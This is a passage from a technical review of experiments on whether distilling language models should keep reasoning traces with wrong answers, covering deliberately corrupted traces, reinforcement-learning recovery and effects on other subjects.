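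Filtering mattered much more with an even weaker teacher. A 0.5B model that solved only 32.2% of the MATH test wrote traces for the 7B student. Training on all of them lowered the student's score on that test from 60.2% to 52.0%, while training on only the correct ones raised it to 69.2%. The value of wrong traces evidently depends on how well the teacher reasons when it fails.

Yuan and colleagues also compared teachers that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning with teachers that had not. The 7B student scored 71.2% on the MATH test when trained on traces from a 1.5B reasoning teacher, and 67.2% with traces from an ordinary 32B model. The 32B teacher was much more accurate on the AMC questions, scoring 42.5% against the 1.5B teacher's 27.5%. This result suggests, as the behavioural hypothesis does, that a teacher's way of working matters more than its accuracy. Filtering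 still helped, however. When the student trained only on the 1.5B teacher's correct traces, its score rose to 79.0%, close to the 80.2% that the same model reached through reinforcement learning.

### Fifty solutions

Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) ran the test on a far smaller scale in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*. They had QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, write 512 solutions to each of 50 competition-style problems. They chose one correct solution per problem, averaging about 3,400 tokens, and fine-tuned the Qwen2.5-32B base model on these 50 examples. For comparison, they picked 50 solutions with properly formatted but wrong answers from the same pool.

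On 256 problems from recent AIME and HMMT competitions, the student trained on wrong solutions scored 21.2% and the one trained on correct solutions scored 19.3%. With a majority vote over 64 answers, both scored 33.6%. The 21.2% score is within the range of variation between equally reasonable sets of correct solutions. For example, a student trained on five correct solutions for each of 10 problems, instead of one for each of 50, also scored 21.2%.

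Students trained on 50 wrong solutions from a reasoning model scored higher than students trained on correct solutions from other sources. Du and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model without long reasoning, to think aloud, and collected 4,953 correct solutions. A student trained on them scored 11.5%, and having a model insert self-checks into the solutions hardly changed the score. Experienced competition solvers also wrote detailed solutions to the 50 problems and revised them three times, but students trained on these scored between 3.9% and 5.5%. Du and colleagues suspect that the human solutions did badly partly because several people wrote them in different styles.

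Smaller students still scored poorly after training on fifty examples, even when every solution was correct. Qwen2.5-7B scored below the 11.7% of an ordinary 72B mathematics model, and Qwen2.5-14B scored only slightly above that.

### Different problems and mostly sound steps

These results are weaker evidence against the filter than they appear, because the wrong and correct sets also differ in their mix of problems. A problem with pass rate $\rho$ contributes to the wrong set in proportion to $1-\rho$. If the teacher writes 16 traces for each of three problems with pass rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05, the expected numbers of wrong traces are 1.6, 8 and 15.2. The hardest problem then supplies 61% of the wrong set but only 3% of the correct set. In the weak-teacher experiment, which had one trace per problem, the two sets had no problems in common.

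If hard problems are better training material, that benefit could hide the harm done by wrong answers. When Tong and colleagues shifted correct data towards harder problems, their weaker students gained three to five points, more than most of the gaps between correct and wrong traces. Other results suggest that difficulty matters less. Students in the 3,000-problem experiment did about as well with problems they could already solve, and Du and colleagues found that correct solutions to easy problems worked as well as those to hard ones (21.2% against 19.4%). Their test comes closest to a fair comparison, because both sets came from the same 50 problems, but it is by far the smallest.

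Wrong traces also usually contain mostly correct reasoning. Suppose that a solution has 20 steps, each with a 4% chance of an error, and that any error makes the answer wrong. About 44% of traces would then be right, close to the 46% in the 3,000-problem experiment. The wrong traces would contain 1.4 errors on average, so 93% of their steps would be correct. Comparing the two sets would then measure the effect of errors in about 7% of the steps. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their wrong traces were nearly correct, and that their conclusion applies most directly to isolated mistakes, not to reasoning that collapses.

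Some traces marked wrong may have right answers. If the checker in the 3,000-problem experiment rejected 10.4% of right answers, the rate Gupta and Joshi found for a rule-based checker, about 2,600 of the 25,778 traces it rejected would have had right answers. If 38.5% of its rejections were mistaken, as in the *TinyV* study, the number would be about 9,900. In *Learning from Mistakes*, a language model sorted 3,660 wrong mathematics traces by type of error and put 2,599 of them in a category called "Evaluation System", which suggests a problem with the answer check, not the reasoning.

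### Students with less to gain

The students in the 3,000-problem experiment started from low scores, between 6.9% and 20.1%. Most were base models, which have not been trained to answer questions. A base model can improve a lot by learning to work step by step and finish with a clearly marked answer, and it can learn this from traces with right or wrong answers. When the gain is 20 points, a small loss caused by wrong answers is easy to overlook.

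Students that started with higher scores got a smaller share of the gain from correct traces when they trained on wrong ones. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and, separately, on the same number of wrong ones. Its average over four mathematics tests rose from 56.7% to 66.3% with correct traces and to 63.1% with wrong ones. The 3.2-point gap is a third of the gain from correct traces, though it is not much larger than Llama's 2.5-point gap in the 3,000-problem experiment. In the weak-teacher experiment, students trained on wrong traces got 65% to 83% of the gain. These comparisons used different teachers and tests, so the starting score may not explain the difference.

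How much a small student gains from long reasoning also depends on the student. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained several base models on the same 20,480 correct traces. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-14B-Base rose from 14.7% to 66.0%, but InternLM2.5-20B-Base only from 1.7% to 16.7%. After training on Countdown game traces, which contain little mathematics beyond simple arithmetic, Qwen3-14B-Base still reached 41.7%, while InternLM reached only 2.3%. Ren and colleagues conclude that stronger students learn habits such as backtracking, whereas weaker ones mainly copy the length of the traces.

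If so, a stronger student might also absorb more of the faulty reasoning in wrong traces, but Ren and colleagues did not test this because they trained on verified traces. They trained their students for eight passes at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, while Yu and colleagues used three passes at a fifth of that rate. Longer training could therefore reveal differences between correct and wrong traces that Yu and colleagues missed.

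None of the wrong-only experiments used a student that could already reason at length. For such a student, the form of the traces is already familiar, and the accuracy of the steps may matter more. The closest evidence comes from Fan and colleagues, whose student was probably a reasoning model. Training on either their filtered or their unfiltered dataset lowered its AIME 2025 score by more than 20 points. With so few examples, training disrupted the student's existing skill more than it added to it, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether a strong student can learn from wrong answers.

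## How much error in the reasoning a student tolerates

A wrong final answer is weak evidence that the reasoning before it is bad. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a problem that asks how many ways there are to choose four courses out of six, if the choice must include English and at least one of the two mathematics courses. The answer is 9. One model-written trace counts some combinations more than once, leaves others out, and still reaches 9 by luck. Another correctly divides the problem into three cases but counts six ways to pick two subjects from three, instead of three ways, and ends at 15. A filter that checks only the final answer keeps the first trace and discards the second, even though the second uses the right method.

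Researchers measure how much bad reasoning a student can tolerate by deliberately damaging correct traces. This keeps the problems and the teacher the same and lets researchers choose the type and amount of error. Traces that fail the answer check naturally, by contrast, tend to come from harder problems, as the previous section described.

### One trace damaged in six ways

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, based their corrupted solutions on real mistakes. They collected 601 wrong answers from a small model and identified six types of error that covered 93.5% of them. They then wrote a program that inserts one such error into a correct GSM8K solution and recalculates every later line, so that the mistake carries through to the answer.

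In one example, two thirds of a class have brown eyes, half of the brown-eyed students have black hair, and six students have both. The question is how many students are in the class.

| Version | Brown-eyed students | Whole class |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 × 2 = 12 | 12 × 3/2 = 18 |
| Calculation error | 6 × 2 = 10.41722 | 10.41722 × 3/2 = 15.626 |
| Hallucination (an invented number) | 8 × 2 = 16 | 16 × 3/2 = 24 |
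| Wrong operator | 6 × 2 = 12 | 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 |
| Wrong operand | 6 × 2 = 12 | 2 × 3/2 = 3 |
| Added step | 6 × 2 × 6 = 72 | 72 × 3/2 = 108 |
| Forgotten step | 6 × 2 = 12 | 12 × 3 = 36 |

The wording around the equations stays the same in every version. Other teams have replaced digits at random, reordered the steps, or had a model invent a nonsensical solution.

### Human, wrong and correct solutions compared

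*Shape of Thought* (ICLR 2026) first examines errors that a model makes on its own. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B-IT write 64 solutions to each training problem. Where both kinds existed, they randomly picked one solution with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. They then trained three small base models separately on the right-answer solutions, the wrong-answer solutions, and the human-written solutions that come with the benchmarks.

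The tests were MATH, GSM8K, the number game Countdown (which has no human solutions) and MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. For MATH there were about 5,800 correct traces, 6,100 wrong ones and 7,500 human solutions. The teacher gave a wrong answer to so few GSM8K problems that the team used only 594 examples of each kind. The table gives each student's best accuracy in percent, in the order human / wrong / correct.

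| Benchmark | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 17 / 19 / 23 | 19 / 23 / 22 | 56 / 53 / 52 |
| GSM8K | 29 / 40 / 38 | 39 / 59 / 58 | 70 / 69 / 70 |
| MBPP | 22 / 26 / 29 | 40 / 43 / 49 | 28 / 45 / 47 |
| Countdown | – / 16 / 36 | – / 21 / 38 | – / 18 / 34 |

Training on wrong traces worked better than training on human solutions in seven of the nine comparisons. The two exceptions are Qwen on MATH and GSM8K, where it scored 53% and 69% before training and had little to gain from any of the data.

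The human solutions are a weak baseline, though. With four worked examples in the prompt and no training, Llama scored 19% on MATH and 39% on GSM8K, the same as after training on the human solutions. The scores are also the highest that each student reached on the test questions at any point in training, which overstates the performance of all the students. Chandra and colleagues also report averages, and by those Llama did worse on MATH with wrong traces (15%) than with human solutions (17%).

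Students trained on correct traces clearly outscored those trained on wrong ones on Countdown and MBPP. On Countdown, where a solution has to combine the given numbers to hit a target exactly, they scored about twice as high. On GSM8K, students trained on wrong traces scored a point or two higher. The wrong traces came from the few problems that the teacher sometimes failed, whereas the team drew the correct ones at random from 6,913, so the wrong set probably contained harder problems.

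The most reliable comparison is Gemma-2-2B on MATH, which the team repeated with five random seeds. The student averaged 16.2% accuracy after training on human solutions, 18.3% on wrong traces and 22.3% on correct ones, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.8 points. Wrong traces did outperform human solutions, but correct traces beat wrong ones by nearly twice that margin.

### Closeness to the student's own text

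Chandra and colleagues propose two reasons why wrong traces are useful. One is that model-written text resembles what the student would write itself, which makes it easier to learn from. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B's loss was 0.86 on the human solutions, 0.57 on the correct traces and 0.58 on the wrong ones.

In a test of this, the 27B model paraphrased the human solutions without changing the logic. With the paraphrases, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MATH rose from 17% to 20% and Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%. Gemma-2-9B reached 34% with correct model-written traces and 32% with wrong ones. On MBPP, paraphrasing the human code added 5 to 18 points.

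The paraphrases therefore helped, but it is less clear that closeness was the reason. Perplexity fell only from 3.996 to 3.873, a drop of about 0.03 in the loss per token, while the gap in starting loss between human and model-written solutions was about ten times as large. Paraphrasing still recovered half of Gemma-2-2B's accuracy gap, so it may have helped in other ways. In the printed example, the human solution stops at the result, and the paraphrase adds the formula for the area of a circle and the closing answer line specified in the test prompt.

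Gemma-2-2B's own traces were not its best training data, although they should be the closest to its distribution. It reached 15% on MATH after training on its own wrong traces and 19% after training on the 27B model's, even though its own set was larger. Llama did about as well with its own correct traces as with the teacher's. Traces closer to the student's distribution are probably easier to learn from, but their quality also matters.

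### Partly valid steps

The other proposed cause is that many wrong traces are mostly sound. Chandra and colleagues tested this by adding errors until the scores fell. They asked the 27B model for solutions that used invented formulas at every step and reached a wrong answer. In one problem, 32 gallons of lemonade need 24 lemons, and the task is to find how many lemons 4 gallons need. The flawed solution multiplies the lemon-to-gallon ratio by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of 4, and gets 9.26 lemons instead of 3.

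The team mixed these solutions with correct traces in different proportions and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture.

| Training data | Accuracy on MATH | Loss at the start of training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 23% | 0.57 |
| 25% deliberately flawed | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% deliberately flawed | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% deliberately flawed | 12% | 0.58 |
| 100% deliberately flawed | 8% | 0.59 |
| Natural wrong traces | 19% | 0.58 |
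| Human solutions | 17% | 0.86 |

Accuracy fell with every increase in the share of flawed traces, including the first. When a quarter of the traces were flawed, the student lost five points, which brought it down to about the accuracy reached with human solutions. At three quarters it was no better than the untrained model, which scored 12% without examples in the prompt, and at 100% it was worse.

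This comparison is the paper's best evidence that partly valid steps help the student. Natural wrong traces and deliberately flawed ones had almost the same starting loss, and all of them ended in a wrong answer, but the student scored 11 points higher after training on the natural ones. If accuracy fell in a straight line from 23% with no flawed traces to 8% with only flawed traces, the four points lost with natural wrong traces would match a dataset in which about a quarter of the traces are flawed. Closeness to what the student already predicts can't fully explain the results, because flawed text that the student found easy to predict taught it to reason badly. The paper tested the mixtures on only one small student and one benchmark, and did not include them in the five-seed check.

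### Altered numbers and shuffled steps

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li and colleagues tested a much stronger student on much longer traces. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averaged 56.7% before training, 66.3% after training on correct traces, and about three points less than that after training on traces with wrong answers. They then damaged the correct traces in two ways.

Some changes affected only the content of individual steps. The team replaced digits with random ones, or removed sentences containing words such as "wait" and "but" that signal a change of mind. To change the structure, the team used another language model to divide each trace into steps, then shuffled the steps, deleted some, or replaced some with steps from other problems' correct traces. These structural changes applied only to the long reasoning, not to the worked solution at the end.

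| Change | 20% or 33% changed | 50% to 70% changed | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random digits | 64.5% | 64.2% (half), 62.0% (70%) | 2.7% |
| Reasoning words removed | 62.3% | 65.9% (half) | 63.0% |
| Steps shuffled | 62.3% | 57.2% (two thirds) | 56.1% |
| Steps deleted | 62.3% | 53.5% (two thirds) | 49.5% |
| Steps from other problems | 63.7% | 52.0% (two thirds) | 44.5% |

With all steps shuffled, the student performed no better than before fine-tuning, and with deleted or foreign steps it performed much worse. It had learned to imitate the style of long reasoning without the substance. More than 92% of the answers from a student trained on shuffled steps opened with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. A student trained on foreign steps might write "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

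Small differences in the table mean little. Removing half the reasoning words appears to work better than removing a fifth, but this is probably chance. The average gives the 30 AIME questions as much weight as the 500 from MATH, and Li and colleagues state in the published version, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), that they trained in a single run. The losses of 10 to 22 points from full structural damage are too large to be chance.

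The sudden collapse with random digits has a simple explanation in the SFT loss. If a share $c$ of the digits is replaced by random ones, the correct digit appears with probability

$$1 - c + \frac{c}{10},$$

and each wrong digit with probability $c/10$. At 70% damage, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time, against 7% for each alternative, so a student that has learned these proportions and picks the likeliest digit still gets it right. At 100% all ten digits are equally likely, and the student learns to write numbers at random. Scattered errors can therefore cancel out as long as the right version remains the most common one.

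Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters and its content hardly does, but the two are not cleanly separate. A combinatorics step in the middle of a geometry solution breaks the structure and is also a false statement about the problem. The student could already do arithmetic and scored 84.8% on MATH before training, so it may not have needed correct numbers to learn from. This fits the behavioural hypothesis of Yu and colleagues.

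### Corrupting the trace and the answer separately

Misra and colleagues used their six error types to separate the effect of a wrong trace from that of a wrong answer. They trained OLMo-2-1B, a small base model, on 6,913 GSM8K solutions. For each error type, they damaged either the first or the last equation in 10% to 100% of the solutions, in steps of ten points. They also used three combinations of trace and answer: both wrong, a wrong trace with the right answer, and a correct trace with a wrong answer. Including the undamaged data, there were $6 \times 2 \times 10 \times 3 + 1 = 361$ versions of the training set.

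The student trained on undamaged data scored 43.61% on pass@2, the share of problems solved in at least one of two attempts. The average score over all types of damage fell steadily as the damaged share rose, reaching 13.80% when every solution was damaged. Before fine-tuning, the model had solved 21.99% of the problems with only one attempt, so training on fully damaged data was worse on average than no fine-tuning.

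Damaging the first equation did more harm than damaging the last, and invented numbers did less harm than the other five error types. Correct traces with wrong answers did the most harm, followed by wrong traces with wrong answers, and then wrong traces with right answers.

Correct reasoning followed by an unrelated final number does the most harm because the scoring program reads only the final answer. A student that learns to end sound derivations this way fails the test. Misra and colleagues did not score the steps separately, so they could not tell how much reasoning skill the student lost. Naturally wrong traces rarely have this defect, because their answers usually follow from their mistaken steps.

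### What reinforcement learning restores

SFT is often followed by reinforcement learning. Misra and colleagues trained each of their students further with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), using the undamaged GSM8K problems and rewarding correct answers. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each problem, here eight, and learns from how their rewards compare.

After reinforcement learning, the damage to the data had almost no effect on scores. The student that started from undamaged data reached 60.71%, and the average at every level of damage was within half a point of that. The worst single version was 1.83 points behind, compared with 43.57 points before reinforcement learning. Across all versions, the score after SFT was practically uncorrelated with the final score.

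Without SFT, however, reinforcement learning brought the base model only to 35.00%. Misra and colleagues suspected that the model mainly needed to learn the layout of a trace, so they wrote tiny examples with one addition problem, one line of working and an answer. In the damaged version, the sums were wrong; for example, 655 + 115 was given as 26. After SFT on eight of these wrong examples, reinforcement learning brought the model to 69.30%, a better score than with thousands of correct GSM8K solutions. They suggest that heavy training on full solutions narrows the range of approaches the model later tries.

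These results come from one model with 1 billion parameters and one easy benchmark, on which a program can check the answer almost perfectly. Reinforcement learning depends on the same answer check as the filter, so a developer whose check is unreliable cannot rely on this repair. Accuracy can also recover when the reasoning does not. According to *Position* (2025), GRPO raised the accuracy of models trained on traces from unrelated problems, but very few of the models' own traces became valid.

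### Errors that harm and errors that do not

Whether an error spreads seems to matter more than whether it occurs. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, distinguished static noise, which corrupts one place in a trace, from dynamic noise, which spreads into later steps. Fine-tuned models were very robust to static noise, but dynamic noise was much more harmful. The later experiments fit this pattern. Li's random digits do not carry over from line to line, and the student coped when 70% of the digits were random. The errors in the GSM8K solutions carry through to the end, and those that started earliest did the most damage.

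Natural wrong traces also contain errors that carry into later steps, but how much of the trace they spoil depends on its length. The brown-eyes solution has only two equations, so a mistake in the first makes both wrong, whereas most of a long trace can still be correct.

Training examples whose answers don't follow from their steps are also harmful. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on ten examples of each kind and measured its average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

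| Ten training examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 37.8% |
| Correct solutions | 64.0% |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 62.6% |
| Steps disrupted | 52.4% |
| Garbled characters | 51.6% |
| Reasoning that does not match the answer | 46.7% |
| Answers without reasoning | 8.3% |

Wrong answers lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, and mismatched reasoning lowered it by 17. Training on the mismatched examples was still better than no training, presumably because this model already knew a good deal of mathematics and ten examples could teach it only how to lay out a solution. An experiment this small gives evidence about format, but little about whether larger amounts of faulty reasoning would damage the student's knowledge.

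A student without such knowledge is a harder test of tolerance for errors in reasoning. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial word problems whose solutions a program can check step by step. The training problems needed up to 15 operations, and the hardest test problems needed 23.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
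|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| 10% scrambled | 99.9% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Taken from other problems | 81.7% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

Scrambling a tenth of the text did not measurably reduce the student's answer accuracy, although none of its own traces then passed the step check. With 30% scrambled, the student still did well on familiar problems but lost about half its accuracy on longer ones. When trained on traces from unrelated problems, it solved nearly all problems of up to four operations, probably without needing the trace, but on the longest problems it did about as well as always answering zero, which scores 15%.

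*Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports the opposite, that swapped traces give accuracy comparable to correct traces and often higher, especially on unfamiliar problems. *Position* describes maze experiments in which accuracy stayed high with all correct or all swapped traces and dipped only when the two were mixed. Swapped traces may do harm only when the student has to work through a long calculation, rather than finding the answer without written steps.

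Checking only the final answer cannot show how flawed a trace's reasoning is. Chandra and colleagues read ten traces with right answers and ten with wrong answers from each of two teachers. For Gemma-2-27B-IT, four of the right-answer traces had fundamentally flawed reasoning, and four of the wrong-answer traces were wrong throughout. For a 14B Qwen model, two of the right-answer traces were fundamentally flawed and three of the wrong-answer traces were wrong throughout. The other wrong-answer traces had only minor problems, but a correctness filter would have discarded them too.

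## Effects on subjects outside the training data

Developers who filter mathematics traces usually check the result on mathematics tests. But fine-tuning changes parameters that the student model uses for every subject, so the filter can also raise or lower scores in subjects outside the training data.

Filtering changes the mix of subjects in a varied dataset, as well as the problems, trace lengths and answer formats the student model sees within a single subject. Habits learned in one subject carry over to others. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, for example, training on science questions improved mathematics scores. If the discarded traces teach a habit that matters more in other subjects, filtering could weaken the student there without noticeably lowering its mathematics scores.

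To measure this, researchers test each student *in-domain*, on the training subject, and *out-of-domain*, on other subjects. The effect of a filter on subject $s$ is

$$D_s = A_s^{\text{filtered}} - A_s^{\text{all}},$$

where $A_s$ is the accuracy in that subject of a student trained on the filtered traces or on all of them. A single average over subjects can hide the effect, because a gain of two points in mathematics cancels a loss of two points in code. The starting model matters too. Ren and colleagues separate the loss of existing abilities, which shows up mainly in models that already follow instructions, from the gain of new ones, which is easier to study in base models.

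### Mathematics traces and general-knowledge tests

The strongest evidence that filtering harms performance in other subjects comes from *Learning from Mistakes* by Tian and colleagues (a different team from the one that compared three teachers on the same queries). They had Qwen3-8B write traces for problems from OpenMathReasoning, a mathematics dataset, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. They labelled a trace correct if its final answer matched the reference, and dropped traces longer than 8,192 tokens. They then sampled equal numbers of correct and wrong traces, about 3,660 of each for mathematics and 8,700 of each for MMLU.

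The students were Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. For each subject, the team trained one copy of each student on the correct traces, one on the wrong traces and one on both, each for 20 passes through the data. The trained copies then answered every question in nine benchmarks once. Four benchmarks covered mathematics, and three covered general reasoning (MMLU, its harder version MMLU-Pro, and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks). The other two were ACPBench, on planning, and HeadQA, on medicine.

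The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B, in percent, after training on mathematics traces.

| Test | Before training | Correct only | Wrong only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four) | 39.25 | 68.24 | 63.75 | 67.35 |
| MMLU | 64.68 | 73.81 | 80.77 | 81.56 |
| MMLU-Pro | 35.77 | 47.21 | 67.70 | 67.63 |
| BBH | 59.27 | 76.54 | 78.95 | 80.90 |
| ACPBench | 37.04 | 46.62 | 48.73 | 48.13 |
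| HeadQA | 68.75 | 81.15 | 81.77 | 81.44 |

The student trained on correct traces scored 4.5 points higher in mathematics, but about 3.1 of those points come from five questions on the 40-question AMC test. On MMLU-Pro, the student trained on wrong traces scored 20.5 points higher. That benchmark has about 12,000 questions, so luck in the sampled answers can't explain the gap, although each student had only one training run. The other four students also scored 13.1 to 21.0 points higher on MMLU-Pro after training on wrong mathematics traces than after training on correct ones.

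The "correct only" and "both" sets come from the same sampling budget, but the combined set has twice as many examples, so 20 passes through it give the student twice as many updates. Size doesn't explain the MMLU-Pro result, because the student trained only on wrong traces had as few examples as the one trained only on correct traces, yet matched the student trained on both. In mathematics, the extra data could be offsetting some harm from the wrong traces. Even with twice as many examples, the 14B student trained on both scored 0.9 points lower there than the one trained only on correct traces.

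The next table shows the differences in percentage points, averaged over all five students. A positive number means students trained only on correct traces did better on average.

| Tests | Mathematics data, against both | Mathematics data, against wrong only | MMLU data, against both | MMLU data, against wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | +0.6 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BBH | −11.9 | −12.0 | +0.7 | +2.4 |
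| ACPBench and HeadQA | −3.8 | −4.1 | −0.9 | −1.4 |

Filtering the mathematics data raised mathematics scores by a third of a point and lowered general reasoning scores by about 12 points. The effect was much smaller in the reverse experiment, where the students trained on MMLU traces. Students trained on correct traces did better on general reasoning, as expected, and slightly worse on mathematics. Most of the mathematics gap came from the 3B, 7B and Llama students. The 14B student scored about one point higher in mathematics with correct traces (61.49% against 60.53%), and the 32B student scored the same with either kind.

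### Varied errors and slower learning

Tian and colleagues explain their results by the variety of the wrong traces. Correct solutions, they argue, tend to follow a few templates, while mistakes come in many kinds, so a student trained on mistakes has to learn whatever is common to all of them. They compare this to invariant risk minimisation, a method for learning features that stay useful across several environments. If each type of error $e$ is an environment with its own loss $R^e$, the method looks for an internal representation $\Phi$ and a predictor $w$ that solve

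$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} R^e(w' \circ \Phi) \ \text{for every } e.$$

The benefit comes from the constraint, which forces a single predictor to be the best one for every type of error. Plain SFT minimises only the summed loss, so the comparison gives a reason to expect a similar benefit but doesn't establish one.

The wrong traces don't fit well with the explanation that variety produced the benefit. A language model sorted them into nine types of error, and 71% of the wrong mathematics traces fell into one type. By the entropy measure that Ahmad and colleagues applied to reasoning patterns, the mathematics errors were as varied as 2.8 equally common types and the MMLU errors as varied as 4.0. If variety were the cause, the MMLU data should have helped more in other subjects, but it helped much less.

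Tian and colleagues also think that correct traces let the student fit shortcuts quickly, and that wrong traces protect it from overfitting. During training, the loss on correct traces dropped abruptly at the start of each new pass, while the loss on wrong traces fell more smoothly and ended at about the same level. In MMLU training, the loss on correct traces fell by 0.001 to 0.023 more than the loss on wrong traces in each of the early passes.

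A student model that overfits should do well on other subjects early in training and then get worse. The table gives MMLU-Pro scores for the researchers' own checkpoints during training on mathematics traces, which can be used to test this.

| Student and data | Before | 5 passes | 10 passes | 15 passes | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, correct | 26.56% | 30.34% | 32.50% | 32.15% | 32.70% |
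| Qwen2.5-7B, wrong | 26.56% | 44.04% | 52.14% | 52.24% | 53.74% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, correct | 39.80% | 46.77% | 51.67% | 51.99% | 54.31% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, wrong | 39.80% | 68.23% | 73.75% | 73.48% | 73.53% |

The students trained on correct traces were already 14 and 21 points behind after five passes. Neither fell much further behind after that, and the 32B student's gap shrank slightly by the end. The difference between the two kinds of data seems to have its effect early in training, which is hard to reconcile with overfitting.

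The third part concerns exploration. Tian and colleagues measured the entropy of the student's next-token probabilities, which is high when the student spreads probability over many continuations. In the students' own reasoning, entropy was about 36% higher after training on wrong traces, and it dropped more sharply when the final answer began. These students also used more words such as "maybe" and "wait" and fewer digits. In one example, the student trained on correct traces settled on $x = 0$ even though the problem ruled it out, while the student trained on wrong traces rejected 3 and then found the correct answer, 5.

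Tian and colleagues treat the entropy results as suggestive, not as proof of a mechanism. Reasoning length is another reason for caution, because the 7B student's reasoning was 5% longer after training on wrong mathematics traces and 15% longer after training on wrong MMLU traces, but the mathematics data gave the far larger advantage in other subjects. Exploration may also be a by-product of learning from harder problems, which are probably more common in the wrong set.

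### Wrong traces with right answers

Many of the mathematics traces marked wrong may be correct, because 2,599 of the 3,660 carry the label "Evaluation System". Tian and colleagues' prompt for the labelling model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, divides this label into two cases: "Incorrect Ground Truth", where the reference answer is wrong, and "Correct Answer Parsing Error", where the answer is right but the checker misread it. A chart in the paper's appendix shows 2,232 traces in the first case and 367 in the second. If these labels are correct, the teacher made a mistake in only 1,061 of the 3,660 traces, or 29%.

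Tian and colleagues took their list of error types from *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), which introduced the DeltaBench benchmark. That list has eight main types, from misunderstandings of the problem to calculation errors, and none concerns the reference answer or the checker. Tian and colleagues seem to have added the ninth type themselves. It isn't a reasoning error, so counting it overstates the variety of mistakes.

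The labels could themselves be wrong. DeltaBench contains 1,236 flawed traces in which people marked the faulty sections. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model tested, located the first error in only 57% of them, and scores dropped as traces got longer. Some reasoning models, including an earlier Gemini, tended to assume that a trace was correct without checking it properly. A labelling model that did the same would attribute the teacher's mistakes to the reference answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro is newer than the models in that test and could see the reference answer, but it had to choose one label for every trace, with no option for "unsure".

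Even if half of the 2,599 labels were mistaken, more than a third of the mathematics traces marked wrong would have right answers, which is close to the share of mistaken rejections in the *TinyV* study. For MMLU, a smaller share got this label (2,024 of 8,697, or 23%), and logical errors were the largest group.

The experiment therefore partly compares correct answers to problems with reliable answer keys with correct answers to problems with unreliable ones. This weakens the claim that student models learn from mistakes, but it strengthens the practical case against the filter, because a developer using the same answer check would have discarded many sound traces. However, problems with unreliable keys may also differ in topic, wording or answer format, which could have caused the gap.

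Some of the traces marked wrong were certainly wrong. In one, the problem was to find a car's average speed from a distance graph. Every two grid lines on the axis represented 40 miles, but the teacher read each grid line as 40 miles, so it got 320 miles in five hours, or 64 miles an hour. The right answer is 32. The teacher checked its arithmetic several times but never rechecked the scale. Apart from the misread scale, the trace is a good demonstration of how to work from a graph.

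### Whether the scorer could read the answers

The MMLU-Pro gap is large enough that it may reflect answer format as well as reasoning. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, and the student model has to name a letter. A student trained on mathematics has been trained to end with a number or an expression. If it gives the content of the right option without its letter, an automatic scorer may mark it wrong.

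Before training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.47% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing among ten options would score 10%, and 2.30% on HeadQA. Scores that far below chance mean that most responses contained no answer the scorer could read, so the gains from fine-tuning in this study partly measure how well students learned to give a readable answer. The same model's 66.49% on MMLU may be a copying error, because it is identical to the score of the student trained on all the MMLU traces.

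The gap between MMLU and MMLU-Pro scores is a second clue. For Qwen2.5-14B, it was 28.9 points before training and 26.6 after training on correct mathematics traces, but 13.1 after training on incorrect ones. The student trained on correct MMLU traces, which end in letters unlike the mathematics traces, had a similar gap of 14.8 points. The student trained on incorrect mathematics also scored higher than the MMLU-trained student on MMLU-Pro, at 67.70% against 65.26%. Incorrect mathematics traces seem unlikely to teach more general knowledge than correct answers to general-knowledge questions.

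Format can't be the full explanation, however. HeadQA also consists of multiple-choice questions, on which the four Qwen students trained on correct traces were only 0.6 to 3.3 points behind. Tian and colleagues do not report how many responses the scorer failed to read, which would settle the matter. It would also help to know how many of the wrong mathematics traces end in a letter. If the teacher answered "B" to a problem whose reference was a number, the checker would have marked the trace wrong, and students trained on the wrong set would have practiced answering with letters. This is a guess, but anyone with the data could check it.

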